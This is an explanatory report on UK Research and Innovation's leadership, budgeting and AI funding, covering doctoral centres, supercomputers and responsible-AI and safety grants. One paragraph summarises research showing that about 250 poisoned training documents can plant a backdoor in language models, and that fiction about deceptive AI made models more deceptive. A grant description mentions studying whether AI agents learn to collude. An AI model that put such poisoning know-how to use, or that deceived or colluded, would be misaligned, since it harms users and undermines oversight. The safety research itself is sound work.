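# The leadership of UK Research and Innovation and its funding of AI research

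## UKRI, its leaders and how it decides what to fund

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is Britain's largest public funder of research. It spends over £9 billion a year on work in universities, institutes and companies, and employs several thousand researchers of its own. The government plans to spend £86 billion on research and development between April 2026 and March 2030. UKRI will handle £38.6 billion (45%) of that, according to its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation*. Artificial intelligence has become one of the larger items in its budget. How much of that spending UKRI's leaders decide, and how much ministers decide, depends on the law that set UKRI up and on how it draws up its budget.

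Parliament created UKRI through the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, and it began work in April 2018. It has nine parts, each run by an executive chair. Seven are research councils, which fund the arts and humanities, the biological sciences, the social sciences, engineering and physical sciences, medicine, the natural environment, and large scientific facilities. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) leads on AI. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) funds the large facilities and pays most of Britain's subscriptions to international experiments. The other two parts are Innovate UK, which supports companies, and Research England, which pays block grants to English universities.

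The merger was meant to improve coordination. Ian Chapman, the present chief executive, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that before the merger there was "some territorial behaviour between the councils", which were in effect competing for the same Treasury money (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Neither the peers nor Chapman had had the opportunity to correct the transcript.

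The Act also put into law the Haldane principle, named after Richard Haldane, who wrote a 1918 report on the workings of government. When ministers fund UKRI, they must have regard to the principle that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. Chapman told the peers, more loosely, that experts rather than ministers should take these decisions. The principle protects the choice between individual proposals, but ministers can still decide how large the budget for AI should be.

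### The chief executives and the chairs

Mark Walport, the first chief executive, had the job of turning nine organisations into one. He was a physician and immunologist who had directed the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, and then served as the government's chief scientific adviser. He led UKRI from its launch until 2020. The first chair, John Kingman, had been second permanent secretary at the Treasury. Ministers appointed him in 2016, before the Act had passed, to oversee UKRI's creation, and he stayed until 2021.

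Ottoline Leyser, a plant biologist, succeeded Walport in June 2020. She was Regius Professor of Botany at Cambridge and, BusinessCloud reported, joined UKRI on secondment. She announced in January 2024 that she would not seek a second term, and UKRI said her five years would end in June 2025. Much of her work was internal. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Chapman credited her with rebuilding the senior team, beginning a common culture and taking on the replacement of UKRI's business software, a task he said no chief executive wants. He added that the new systems were in place but not yet fully working. Her best-known idea about funding, borrowed from Scrabble, was to look for "triple word scores", grants that serve several public purposes at once. Chapman told the peers that he agreed, provided the extra benefits stayed secondary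 to the main one.

Andrew Mackenzie, a former chief executive of the mining company BHP, followed Kingman as chair in 2021 and served alongside both Leyser and Chapman.

Chapman is a physicist who spent his whole earlier career at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the public body for fusion research, which he joined as a graduate and ran for nine years. He also sat on UKRI's board from February 2024 until the government named him as chief executive a year later. He took up the post on 20 August 2025, according to UKRI's *Professor Sir Ian Chapman*. His brief was more specific than Leyser's, which was to bring the councils together. In its press release, *Professor Sir Ian Chapman appointed next CEO of UK Research and Innovation*, the government gave him a "refreshed mission" with economic growth at the heart of public research spending. Chapman appears to hold this view sincerely, since he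 told MPs that research is the one asset that could let Britain grow faster than its peers, and that this was why he took the job.

The current chair is Leszek Borysiewicz, an immunologist who previously led the Medical Research Council and was vice-chancellor of Cambridge. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned him as the government's preferred candidate on 22 April 2026. Chapman had told MPs that Mackenzie's term would end at the end of June, but Mackenzie still chaired the board meeting on 15 July (UKRI, 2026). Borysiewicz attended that meeting as an observer and took over afterwards.

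UKRI's chief executive runs the organisation and answers to Parliament for its spending. The chair leads the board, which oversees the chief executive and gives ministers UKRI's formal advice on its budget. Chapman called the chair "my boss". Mackenzie also headed the committee on senior appointments and pay, which in July 2026 approved Chapman's performance-related pay for the previous year. The chair and chief executive have sometimes had different access to ministers. George Freeman, a Conservative MP and former science minister, recalled that the chair in his time would see only the Secretary of State, while Leyser met Freeman. Chapman said he meets the science minister every fortnight and the Secretary of State regularly.

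### How a budget is decided

In July 2026 Lord Drayson, another former science minister, asked whether UKRI, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a particular minister or the Treasury was responsible for the squeeze on physics funding. Chapman answered the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee by going through the procedure from the beginning.

At a spending review, when the government sets departments' budgets for several years, each council makes a recommendation to UKRI's executive team, which makes its own recommendation to the board. The board advises the Secretary of State on how to divide the available money between councils and projects. The Secretary of State and the Treasury must both approve the division before UKRI publishes it. After that, Chapman said, decisions within each council's budget are operational matters for UKRI. The most recent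 round took about 12 weeks at the end of 2025, and UKRI published the result that December.

STFC's budget shows how much freedom the last stage leaves UKRI. The government approved a roughly flat budget for STFC, while UKRI forecast that rising costs would open a gap of £160 million. It was up to UKRI to close the gap. It found an extra £135 million by having other councils delay projects, kept the three largest multidisciplinary facilities open, and cut discovery research in particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics by 2.7% over four years. Chapman denied that political factors had played any part. But by approving a flat budget while costs were rising, the government had already decided that something would have to be cut or delayed, and UKRI could only choose what.

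Ministers also influence the advice they receive. Chapman told the peers that government sets UKRI's priorities "at the highest level", and that the government's industrial strategy, its plan for eight growth sectors, strongly influences how UKRI divides money between industries. In February, MPs asked him whether UKRI or DSIT identifies new priorities, and he said everybody involved does. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, found this "slightly vague". Chapman then said that UKRI may push back with advice, but that government ultimately sets UKRI's objectives.

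At the lowest level of this process, the experts whom the Haldane principle protects review and compare applications. About one application in five succeeds, and the median wait from submission to award is 189 days.

On 22 July, eight days after Chapman appeared before the Lords, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the redistribution of the work of DSIT, then UKRI's parent department. Support for science, from basic research to growing companies, went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government unit that tests advanced AI models, went to the Cabinet Office. The announcement did not mention UKRI by name. In November, UKRI's *Preferred candidate named for Research England Executive Chair* reported that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had named the next head of Research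 England, which suggests that the business department is UKRI's new parent. If so, the ministers who approve UKRI's AI budget no longer run the government's AI strategy.

### From councils to buckets

Until 2026 UKRI divided most of its money by council, and so by discipline. Since April 2026 it has divided it by purpose, under four headings that everyone involved calls buckets:

- curiosity-driven research, £14.5 billion over four years
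- applied research on government and social priorities, £8.3 billion
- support for innovative companies, £7.4 billion
- the foundations beneath all of these, such as training and infrastructure, £8.4 billion

The government department DSIT set out the first three buckets in October 2025, and UKRI fitted its budget to them. Freeman told Chapman that he had pushed for similar priorities as a minister but could not get them adopted because Leyser was dealing with so many internal problems. Chapman already supported the bucket design and called himself "a complete fan".

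AI was one of Chapman's two main examples. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that on some subjects "literally every single council" had been paying for its own programme, including the councils for the arts and the social sciences. Nobody could easily see a coherent national programme for AI. The councils worked as "a sort of federation of the willing", he said, and sometimes duplicated one another. When a decision was due, UKRI would call a committee at which nobody was sure who was accountable. Now each priority area has one budget, one programme board with members from across the councils, and one executive chair who answers for it, known as the senior responsible owner. Charlotte Deane, the executive chair of EPSRC, has that role for AI, and Chapman named her for quantum technologies too.

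UKRI no longer announces an overall settlement for each council, as Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported. It still gives a breakdown by council only for curiosity-driven research grants.

Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, complained that DSIT had told the MPs comparison with earlier years was not possible. She argued that without a comparison the committee could not scrutinise the change, and that Chapman was getting "a pass" on his starting point. Chapman first agreed that a comparison was impossible, then said it was possible but would take a great deal of work, because UKRI had never labelled its old grants by purpose. He likened it to timing a train journey after someone has rebuilt the whole rail network. Onwurah suggested that a language model could sort the old grants. Chapman instead gave a rough estimate that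 about half of the old budget went to curiosity-driven research, a quarter to applied research and a quarter to companies, and said the new split was more or less the same.

The published figures confirm the second half of that. Excluding the foundations, the new budget divides 48%, 28% and 24%. The figures cannot confirm the first half, which rests on UKRI's own mapping of old grants. Chapman promised to send the committee a high-level version of that mapping. Later in the session he conceded to Zeichner that where UKRI decides to fund something less, it should show what it used to spend. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research, had similar trouble with the figures. It could not tell whether a dip in university block funding in 2027–28 was a real cut or a transfer between buckets.

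### The £1.6 billion for AI

UKRI's headline figure for AI is £1.6 billion over the four years to March 2030, an average of about £400 million a year, or some 4% of an annual budget of over £9 billion. The published allocations confirm the total, which combines one budget line for applied research and another for companies.

| Financial year | Applied research on AI (£m) | Support for AI companies (£m) | Together (£m) | Share of UKRI's budget |
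|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 143 | 101 | 244 | 2.6% |
| 2027–28 | 254 | 109 | 363 | 3.8% |
| 2028–29 | 340 | 115 | 455 | 4.6% |
| 2029–30 | 397 | 127 | 524 | 5.2% |
| Four years | 1,133 | 452 | 1,584 | 4.1% |

The small differences in the sums are due to rounding. Annual spending more than doubles between the first year and the last, and nearly all of the increase is in applied research. Times Higher Education reported that AI spending would reach almost £400 million a year by 2030, but that figure matches the research line alone and leaves out the £127 million for companies.

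UKRI has called AI its "biggest single investment area" for the period. AI does receive the most of any named industrial sector over the four years, with life sciences close behind at £1,508 million. In 2026–27, however, it ranks fourth, after life sciences, advanced manufacturing and clean energy, and on present plans it does not take the lead until 2028–29. UKRI has also called the sum a "record". It may well be, but the published figures cannot establish this. UKRI itself warned, in the explainer that accompanied the allocations, that readers could not directly compare them with past spending on a sector.

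UKRI does not control how all of the £1.6 billion is spent. Some of it pays for work that UKRI carries out on DSIT's behalf, according to the government announcement *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, and the amount may change as plans are settled. UKRI's tables do not show that portion separately. DSIT officials also sat on the AI programme board while the programme was taking shape, and Chapman told MPs that UKRI was talking to government about sovereign AI capability "on an almost daily basis". Deane is accountable for the programme, but ministers approved the total.

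The figure also excludes work by researchers in other fields, such as biologists, who use AI on grants from other programmes, and AI research funded as curiosity-driven science. The £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh is budgeted separately. Adding it would bring the share to about 6% of UKRI's budget, though the machine is for other sciences as well. Most spending on training is in the bucket for foundations. The 4% is therefore best read as the share of its budget that UKRI has set aside specifically for AI. Its total spending on AI is higher, but nobody has published the amount.

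In February, Chapman gave MPs a rough list of what the money is for. UKRI would back new kinds of model, including narrow models and ones that run on local devices, that might one day take market share from today's large language models. It would also apply AI in particular industries, help companies adopt it, and pay for the supporting infrastructure and skills.

### The 2026 to 2031 strategy and the reorganisation

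UKRI published a five-year strategy on 13 July 2026, the day before the Lords questioned Chapman. The strategy is based on a mission he often repeats, to "advance knowledge, improve lives and drive growth". Four of its five goals match the buckets, and the fifth is to reform UKRI itself. Under these goals, Chapman has set roughly 50 results for the year, each with a named owner, and he has promised quarterly progress reports. One target is to cut grant processing time by at least half by 2031, and he told the peers that "the organisation gulped" at it. More broadly, UKRI intends to do fewer things on a larger scale, because Chapman thinks a medium-sized economy cannot be good at everything.

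The reform has since affected UKRI's own staff. Chapman wrote in *One year of leading UKRI* (2026) that each council was working out a new operating model, and conceded that the changes were having "negative implications" for some researchers. On 13 October UKRI opened a voluntary exit scheme, citing the need to remove duplicated work, the need for newer skills, including commercial skills and the use of AI, and cost pressures at STFC. UKRI said that this was not a redundancy programme and that redundancies remained a last resort.

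Prospect, a trade union that represents staff at STFC and elsewhere in UKRI, told Chapman in November that it had "lost confidence" in him, in a letter from its general secretary, Mike Clancy (Salmon, 2026, *Trade union has “lost confidence” in UKRI chief executive*). Clancy objected to the exit scheme and the reductions at STFC, and complained that nobody had seriously assessed their economic impact. Borysiewicz, who had been chair for four months, and the science minister, Chris McDonald, both said they had full confidence in Chapman.

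## Doctoral centres, research hubs and supercomputers

Most of UKRI's spending on AI has gone on people or computers. Ministers have usually decided to provide the money for people, and UKRI has then run a competition and picked the winners. Ministers have controlled the computers more closely. They, not UKRI's leaders, decided to cancel two large computing projects in 2024 and to revive them in 2025.

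### Doctoral centres

A Centre for Doctoral Training takes in a group of PhD students every year and trains them together in one field. Companies contribute money and research problems. UKRI funded its first AI centres in 2018, when Walport was chief executive. The government prompted the funding after Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, led a review of the AI industry for ministers that stressed investment in skills. Universities competed for the centres, and UKRI supplied £100 million for 16 of them at 14 universities, Times Higher Education reported. Companies including Amazon, Google and Rolls-Royce added £78 million, and the universities added £23 million.

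The centres were to train 1,000 students, over five years according to Times Higher Education and eight according to UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*. The figures probably differ because the centres recruit for five years and the last recruits need several more to finish. UKRI's share comes to about £100,000 a student. When the first 200 students started in October 2019, the UK government's *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare* announced £200 million for AI places, only about half of it public money.

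The next round came in 2023, under Leyser. Universities sent in outline proposals, and UKRI invited the best to submit full ones by July. It then announced awards totalling £117 million to 12 centres at 16 universities, in subjects such as trustworthy AI, healthcare and agriculture. Their first students began in the 2024–25 academic year. The average award was £9.75 million a centre, up from £6.25 million in 2018. Rising costs explain part of the increase, since UKRI's minimum PhD stipend had risen by about a quarter between the two rounds.

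It is too early to judge either round by its graduates. The last students from the 2018 round should finish around 2027, and those from the 2023 round well into the 2030s.

In February 2026 Lauren Sullivan, a Labour MP and former life scientist, asked Chapman how many of UKRI's PhD places go to British students. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he did not have the number, "but I know it is declining". Sullivan blamed competition for places, which in practice means applicants need a master's degree that many British students cannot afford. Chapman did not dispute this. He said he wanted more British PhD students in AI, quantum technology and defence, and that UKRI was discussing ideas with two government departments but had no policy yet. He also defended international recruitment, saying that a world-class system will always attract people from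 abroad.

In its delivery plan for 2026–27, UKRI undertook to increase home students' participation in the PhDs that EPSRC supports. It set no target for that increase, but it did set targets of 5,000 new doctoral studentships across all subjects and access to AI training for at least 90% of UKRI-funded doctoral students. The training target is the larger change for AI, because the doctoral centres produce specialists, whereas UKRI now also wants researchers in subjects such as history and chemistry to be able to use AI.

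### Hubs, labs and fellowships

In February 2024, while Leyser still led UKRI, EPSRC put £80 million into nine AI hubs, research centres that each span several universities. It chose the hubs by competition and gave them an average of about £9 million each. Three work on the mathematics behind AI. The other six cover healthcare, chemistry, electronics, generative models, collective intelligence (learning from data about large groups of people) and AI that runs on devices at the edge of a network.

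The two research labs that UKRI announced in June 2026, under Chapman, are closer to his preference for fewer, larger projects. They will share up to £60 million from EPSRC. University College London (UCL) leads the SOFAIR Lab, which will develop open-source models that run on widely available hardware. Oxford leads the BOLD Lab, which is looking for ways for AI to learn without vast centralised computing power. EPSRC had planned a single lab with £40 million. UKRI presented the change as going further than planned. The total is higher, but each lab can now expect about £30 million at most. Only the first £8 million for each lab is certain, because UKRI made the rest depend on an assessment in autumn 2026.

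According to *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026), Britain cannot match big technology companies on cash and computing. The largest cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025, a rate that would use up the labs' £60 million in two to three hours. The labs avoid large-scale training mainly because of this gap. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, proposes to look for "fundamentally new ways to build AI" instead. David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, also argues on scientific grounds that there is room for a different design, because today's systems share similar designs and make similar basic errors. Both want Britain to depend less on a handful of foreign suppliers.

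It is a reasonable bet, but it has two difficulties. Researchers often have to test a new method at large scale before anyone will trust it over the existing ones, so showing that a cheaper method works may itself be expensive. And if the labs publish their work openly, the companies with the most computing power can adopt whatever succeeds. Britain would still gain trained people and perhaps some companies, and each lab has £2 million set aside for at least ten doctoral students.

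In its most recent award, on 16 November 2026, UKRI named 20 Turing AI Fellows at a cost of more than £39 million, or nearly £2 million each. EPSRC runs the scheme, which is separate from the Alan Turing Institute. Three of the fellowships are meant to bring leading AI researchers to Britain, and the other 17 are for experts in other disciplines who want to use AI. Neil Cummins, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, will use AI to read more than a million handwritten wills. Jocelyn Monroe, a physicist at Oxford, will use the search for dark matter to develop AI that identifies extremely rare events more reliably.

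### Why researchers need public computers

Training a large AI model means running many specialised chips together for weeks. This computing time is usually measured in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics chip working for one hour. A UCL team building language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and other British languages has used more than half a million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. At $2 an hour, roughly what cheaper cloud companies charged for a comparable chip in 2025, that would have cost over $1 million, more than many research grants are worth. A group at King's College London trains its cancer-diagnosis system on Isambard-AI partly for confidentiality, because the patients' data never has to leave the country.

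Before Isambard-AI, public supercomputers fell well short of demand. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that the existing systems were routinely oversubscribed, so researchers went elsewhere or limited their ambitions. Most of those systems were also within 18 months of the end of their lives.

### Isambard-AI and Dawn

The government announced the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for AI, in March 2023. Ministers decided to create it, and DSIT leads it. UKRI has been a funder and partner, first under Leyser and now under Chapman.

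| Machine | Host | AI chips | Public money | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn | Cambridge | About 1,000 from Intel | Perhaps £25m | Late 2023 |
| Isambard-AI | Bristol | 5,448 from Nvidia | £225m | July 2025 |
| Zenith | Cambridge | AMD MI355X | £36m | 2026 |
| National AI supercomputer | Not chosen by July 2026 | A mixture of types | £750m | Planned for 2030 |

The University of Cambridge created Dawn, the first of the supercomputers, with UKRI, Intel, Dell and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which Chapman ran at the time. Dawn was the fastest AI supercomputer in Britain at its launch, according to the university's *Cambridge, Intel and Dell join forces on UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reported that the initial stage of the AI Research Resource cost £250 million. The table's £25 million for Dawn is inferred by subtracting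 the £225 million that went to Isambard-AI.

Isambard-AI is several times larger. Ministers announced in September 2023 that Bristol would host it, and DSIT paid the university through UKRI and STFC. The university's supercomputing centre built the machine with the manufacturer HPE and with Nvidia, and now runs it.

Researchers, small companies and public bodies do not pay for time on these machines, but they must apply for it. In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) offered two routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2025). DSIT also changed how it chose between projects, having concluded that the old procedures were meant to keep the machines busy and gave too little weight to results. It would favour "big bets over small wins" and projects that fit national priorities. It also planned themed calls for larger scientific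 projects in fields such as fusion, materials and medical research.

When ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test AI for safety, they promised it priority on the new supercomputers. In the roadmap, DSIT turned this promise into a guaranteed share for the institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It also guaranteed a share for Sovereign AI, a government fund that backs AI start-ups, but did not give the size of either share. Each body divides its own share among projects, so UKRI's peer reviewers have no say in how those shares are used.

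The institute has used its time for research as well as testing. In a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, it measured how many malicious documents someone would have to add to a language model's training data to plant a hidden vulnerability, or "backdoor". It found that about 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model sizes, although most people had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. The institute also worked with Geodesic Research, which trained models from scratch on invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. Stories of deceptive AI made the models more deceptive, and stories of well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, even when they were only 0.1% of the data.

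### What the machines have achieved

London Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the set-up and early operation of the two machines for the government, which published the report in November 2026. It called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure. Researchers at 43 universities had run 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, though people who have had free computing time are likely to judge it generously. A companion report put the return on Britain's public spending on AI computing at £6 for every £1, but that figure is largely a forecast because the machines had opened so recently.

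Sources disagree somewhat about whether the machines are big enough. London Economics found that capacity had met demand in the period it studied, though there were signs of strain as Sovereign AI began allocating time. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reported that every call for time on Isambard-AI had been oversubscribed. Bristol has an interest in showing high demand because it hopes to expand. But its figures cover the whole first year of full operation, in which Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, and the more recent evidence supports its account.

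Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips would provide about 48 million GPU hours if they all ran without a break for a year. Start-ups asked for more than 67 million in the first three months of Sovereign AI's offer, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The fund responded in June 2026 by doubling the computing time reserved for the start-ups it supports. Unless total capacity grows as fast, the extra time has to come from other users, including academics.

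Isambard-AI is small by commercial standards, drawing about 5 megawatts. According to the roadmap, the United States, the United Arab Emirates and several European countries are building AI campuses that will each draw more than a gigawatt, some 200 times as much. Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 chips in 2025, nearly 40 times as many as Isambard-AI. A company can also devote most of a data centre to one model. If 1,000 projects shared Isambard-AI equally, each would have the equivalent of five or six chips running all year. That is enough for much useful science, including the safety studies above, but not for training a leading commercial model.

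### The cancelled money and the Compute Roadmap

In 2023 the Conservative government promised an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh for general scientific use and a further £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Labour shelved both in August 2024, a month after taking office. Edinburgh had already spent £31 million preparing a building for the supercomputer. Ministers said their predecessors had announced the projects without setting aside money. The Conservatives rejected this, and the two parties argued about it for a long time. Isambard-AI went ahead because its money was already committed.

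The government reversed course in less than a year. In January 2025 it accepted advice from the technology investor Matt Clifford to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. In June the spending review provided up to £750 million for Edinburgh, and the roadmap followed in July, a month before Chapman took over at UKRI. The roadmap included over £1 billion for the AI Research Resource, whose capacity is to rise from 21 to 420 AI exaflops. One AI exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, at the low precision good enough for AI.

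Labour eventually promised more than it had cancelled, about £1.75 billion against £1.3 billion, though over a longer period. The cancellation mainly caused delay. The Edinburgh machine should open in 2027 and will replace ARCHER2, the ageing national supercomputer for science. UKRI carried out what ministers had decided. They gave it the Edinburgh money to invest, as UKRI confirmed when it launched the roadmap with DSIT.

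### The expansion by late 2026

Zenith, at Cambridge, is the first addition to the AI Research Resource since the roadmap. UKRI provided £20 million of its £36 million funding and DSIT the other £16 million, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*. The government announced it in January 2026, when Chapman was in post, describing it as a sixfold increase in Dawn's power.

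The largest addition, a national AI supercomputer, is due in 2030. Ministers promised £750 million for it in June 2026, separate from the £750 million for Edinburgh, in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The machine will combine several types of chip, and ministers hope that some will be British designs. In July the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was still inviting potential host sites to come forward, according to its *Expression of Interest* (2026). Because the twentyfold target is also set for 2030, much of the increase may arrive only at the end. DSIT also plans to rent cloud computing and share the cost of new machines with private companies, which could bring some of the increase forward.

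Salmon noted that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. In another report for the government, the consultants Technopolis estimated that Britain's AI users need the equivalent of 33 to 40 billion hours a year on Nvidia's H100 chip, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. That is roughly a thirtyfold rise, so even a twentyfold expansion would not keep up with demand.

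Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand. This is hard to reconcile with its own total of 33 billion hours, of which Isambard-AI's 48 million are only about 0.15%. The 15% probably reflects how survey respondents divide their work between machines, and Technopolis acknowledged that users of the national facilities were likely to be over-represented. Its finding that academics rely on these facilities for just under a third of their computing has the same weakness, but is consistent with the oversubscription at Bristol.

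UKRI has more control over the computers for science in general than over the AI Research Resource. It plans to open at least four new general supercomputing services in 2026–27, with a range of hardware, under the name National Compute Resource. In its AI strategy, UKRI described its role in the AI Research Resource as delivering the government's roadmap in partnership with DSIT.

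## What UKRI funded and said on responsible and safe AI

"Responsible AI" and "AI safety" refer to different research, though officials often use the terms together. Responsible AI is about systems that people already use or soon will. Researchers ask whether those systems treat people fairly, who is accountable when they go wrong, how they affect jobs and public services, and how a hospital or regulator can be sure that they work (assurance). AI safety, in the narrower sense, is about the most advanced systems. Researchers ask whether a model will reliably do what its developers intend (alignment), whether it could help someone build a weapon or attack a network (dangerous capabilities), and whether people could still correct it or switch it off (loss of control).

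UKRI funds responsible AI through its national programme, Responsible AI UK. Most government money for AI safety has gone through the AI Security Institute, which is not part of UKRI, although UKRI has supported two of the institute's grant schemes.

### Responsible AI UK

UKRI announced the £31 million grant to Responsible AI UK on 14 June 2023, when Leyser was chief executive. The grant made up most of a £50 million package, according to The Engineer's *UKRI pledges £50m to develop 'trustworthy' AI*. The University of Southampton leads the consortium. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI there, is the consortium's chief executive, and Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at Glasgow, co-chairs its leadership team, according to the University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to £31m Responsible AI consortium*.

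Ramchurn had directed the hub of an earlier UKRI programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, which began in 2020, cost £33 million and studied when people can rely on machines that act on their own, such as robots and drones. Responsible AI UK covers a wider range of AI, including generative models. Ramchurn told The Engineer that people tend to look at trustworthy AI from "a very technical perspective", by testing it in well-defined settings. He thought this too narrow, so his consortium pairs computer scientists with social scientists and lawyers. UKRI also wanted the researchers to work closely with policymakers and give them evidence for future regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023).

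The Responsible AI UK grant covers four years. UKRI later committed a further £4 million, bringing the total to £35 million. At the time, it valued its whole portfolio of AI investments at £1 billion (UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*). On those figures, Responsible AI UK accounted for about 3.5% of that portfolio.

The consortium passes much of its money on to other teams. In May 2024 it announced its three largest projects, which it calls keystones, each with about £3.5 million in funding.

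Marion Oswald of Northumbria University leads the project on policing and the courts, called PROBabLE Futures. Many police AI tools produce probabilities rather than facts. Oswald worries that a tool takes in data at one stage of the justice system but its output affects people at another, where officials may not know how uncertain it was. A court might, for example, give too much weight to a risk score that the police calculated from patchy records. She said "a miscarriage of justice is only a matter of time". Her team is working with law enforcement on a framework for handling the uncertainty in these tools' outputs.

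Simone Stumpf's project at Glasgow is about audits, which check AI systems for harm. Specialists usually do them, but they may not know what an error would mean to the people it affects. Stumpf's team is building software tools that let people with no background in AI take part. These participants would look for bias and for "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, in four fields.

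The last of the three, led by Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London, deals with the limitations of large language models in medicine and law. Liakata pointed out that British judges may already use such models to summarise cases, and that medical question-answering services were becoming available to the public.

UKRI put some of the extra £4 million into two smaller projects. It gave £750,000 to the Digital Good Network, the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, to bring public opinion into decisions about the technology. The Productivity Institute received £650,000 to find out what would encourage companies to adopt AI responsibly. These two awards and the three keystones make up the £12 million UKRI announced.

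All five projects are about responsible AI, and none is mainly about alignment, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The work on unreliable language models may still prove useful for more advanced systems.

The four-year grant began in June 2023 and runs to mid-2027. In its February 2026 AI framework, UKRI committed to more research of this kind but named neither Responsible AI UK nor a successor.

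The Arts and Humanities Research Council, also part of UKRI, runs a separate programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides, or BRAID. It places researchers inside government departments and regulators, including DSIT and the communications regulator Ofcom, where they can inform policy more directly than by publishing papers. BRAID shares the cost of these fellows with the British Academy. UKRI reported that they work on subjects from AI regulation and safety to intellectual property.

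### The AI Security Institute's grants

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, promised up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety" (DIGIT). *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, from what was then called the AI Safety Institute, explains that the risks depend on both the models and the systems and infrastructure in which people use them, so studying the models alone is not enough. For instance, a hospital or a bank can prepare for the failure of an AI system it depends on. The subject therefore overlaps with both responsible AI and AI safety.

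The Institute paid for the grants, and UKRI ran most of the competition. Universities, companies and non-profit organisations submitted more than 300 applications. EPSRC and Innovate UK led the evaluation, in which over 150 outside reviewers reduced the field to 82. A panel led by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group, then assessed those, and the Institute chose 20, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Fewer than one application in 15 succeeded, compared with about one in five at UKRI. Each award was worth up to £200,000, so the 20 cost at most £4 million, which matches the first instalment reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

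In this arrangement, unlike in an ordinary UKRI grant competition, a unit of a government department picked the winners. The Haldane principle did not rule this out, because it covers the money that ministers give to UKRI, and this money belonged to the Institute.

Two of the winning projects are close to AI safety in the narrow sense. Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford are studying how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer. A team at Edinburgh is examining how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games, which may show whether they could learn to collude without anyone intending it. Carl Macrae at Nottingham is studying how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, and the Health and Safety Executive is studying AI at hazardous industrial sites. Gina Neff of Queen Mary is looking at risks in the workplace. Her project could easily have been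 part of Responsible AI UK, in which she has also been involved.

The Alignment Project, which the Institute launched in 2025, is plainly about AI safety. It began with £15 million. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first awards to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Awards average about £450,000 a project, with a maximum of £1 million. The researchers also get computing time, and advice from the Institute's scientists. The fund's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research.

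UKRI is one of the fund's backers, but the UK government did not say how much UKRI contributed. Excluding OpenAI's share, a little over £21 million came from UKRI, the Institute, Microsoft and 11 other supporters, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. UKRI's contribution to alignment research through the fund is therefore probably much smaller than its £35 million for Responsible AI UK.

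| Programme | Subject | Amount | Who pays | Who chooses projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI UK | Responsible AI | £35m | UKRI | Mainly the consortium |
| Systemic safety grants, first round | Some of each | Up to £4m | The Institute | The Institute, after a review led by UKRI |
| Alignment Project | AI safety | Over £27m | The Institute, UKRI, companies and others | The Institute, with an expert board |

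In October 2026 ministers promised the Institute itself an extra £120 million, along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The £120 million is nearly four times UKRI's original grant to Responsible AI UK and more than four times the funding for the whole Alignment Project. The comparison is rough, because the Institute tests powerful models before their release as well as paying for research. But it suggests that most of the growth in public spending on AI safety is coming from ministers, outside UKRI's budget.

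### What the chief executives told Parliament

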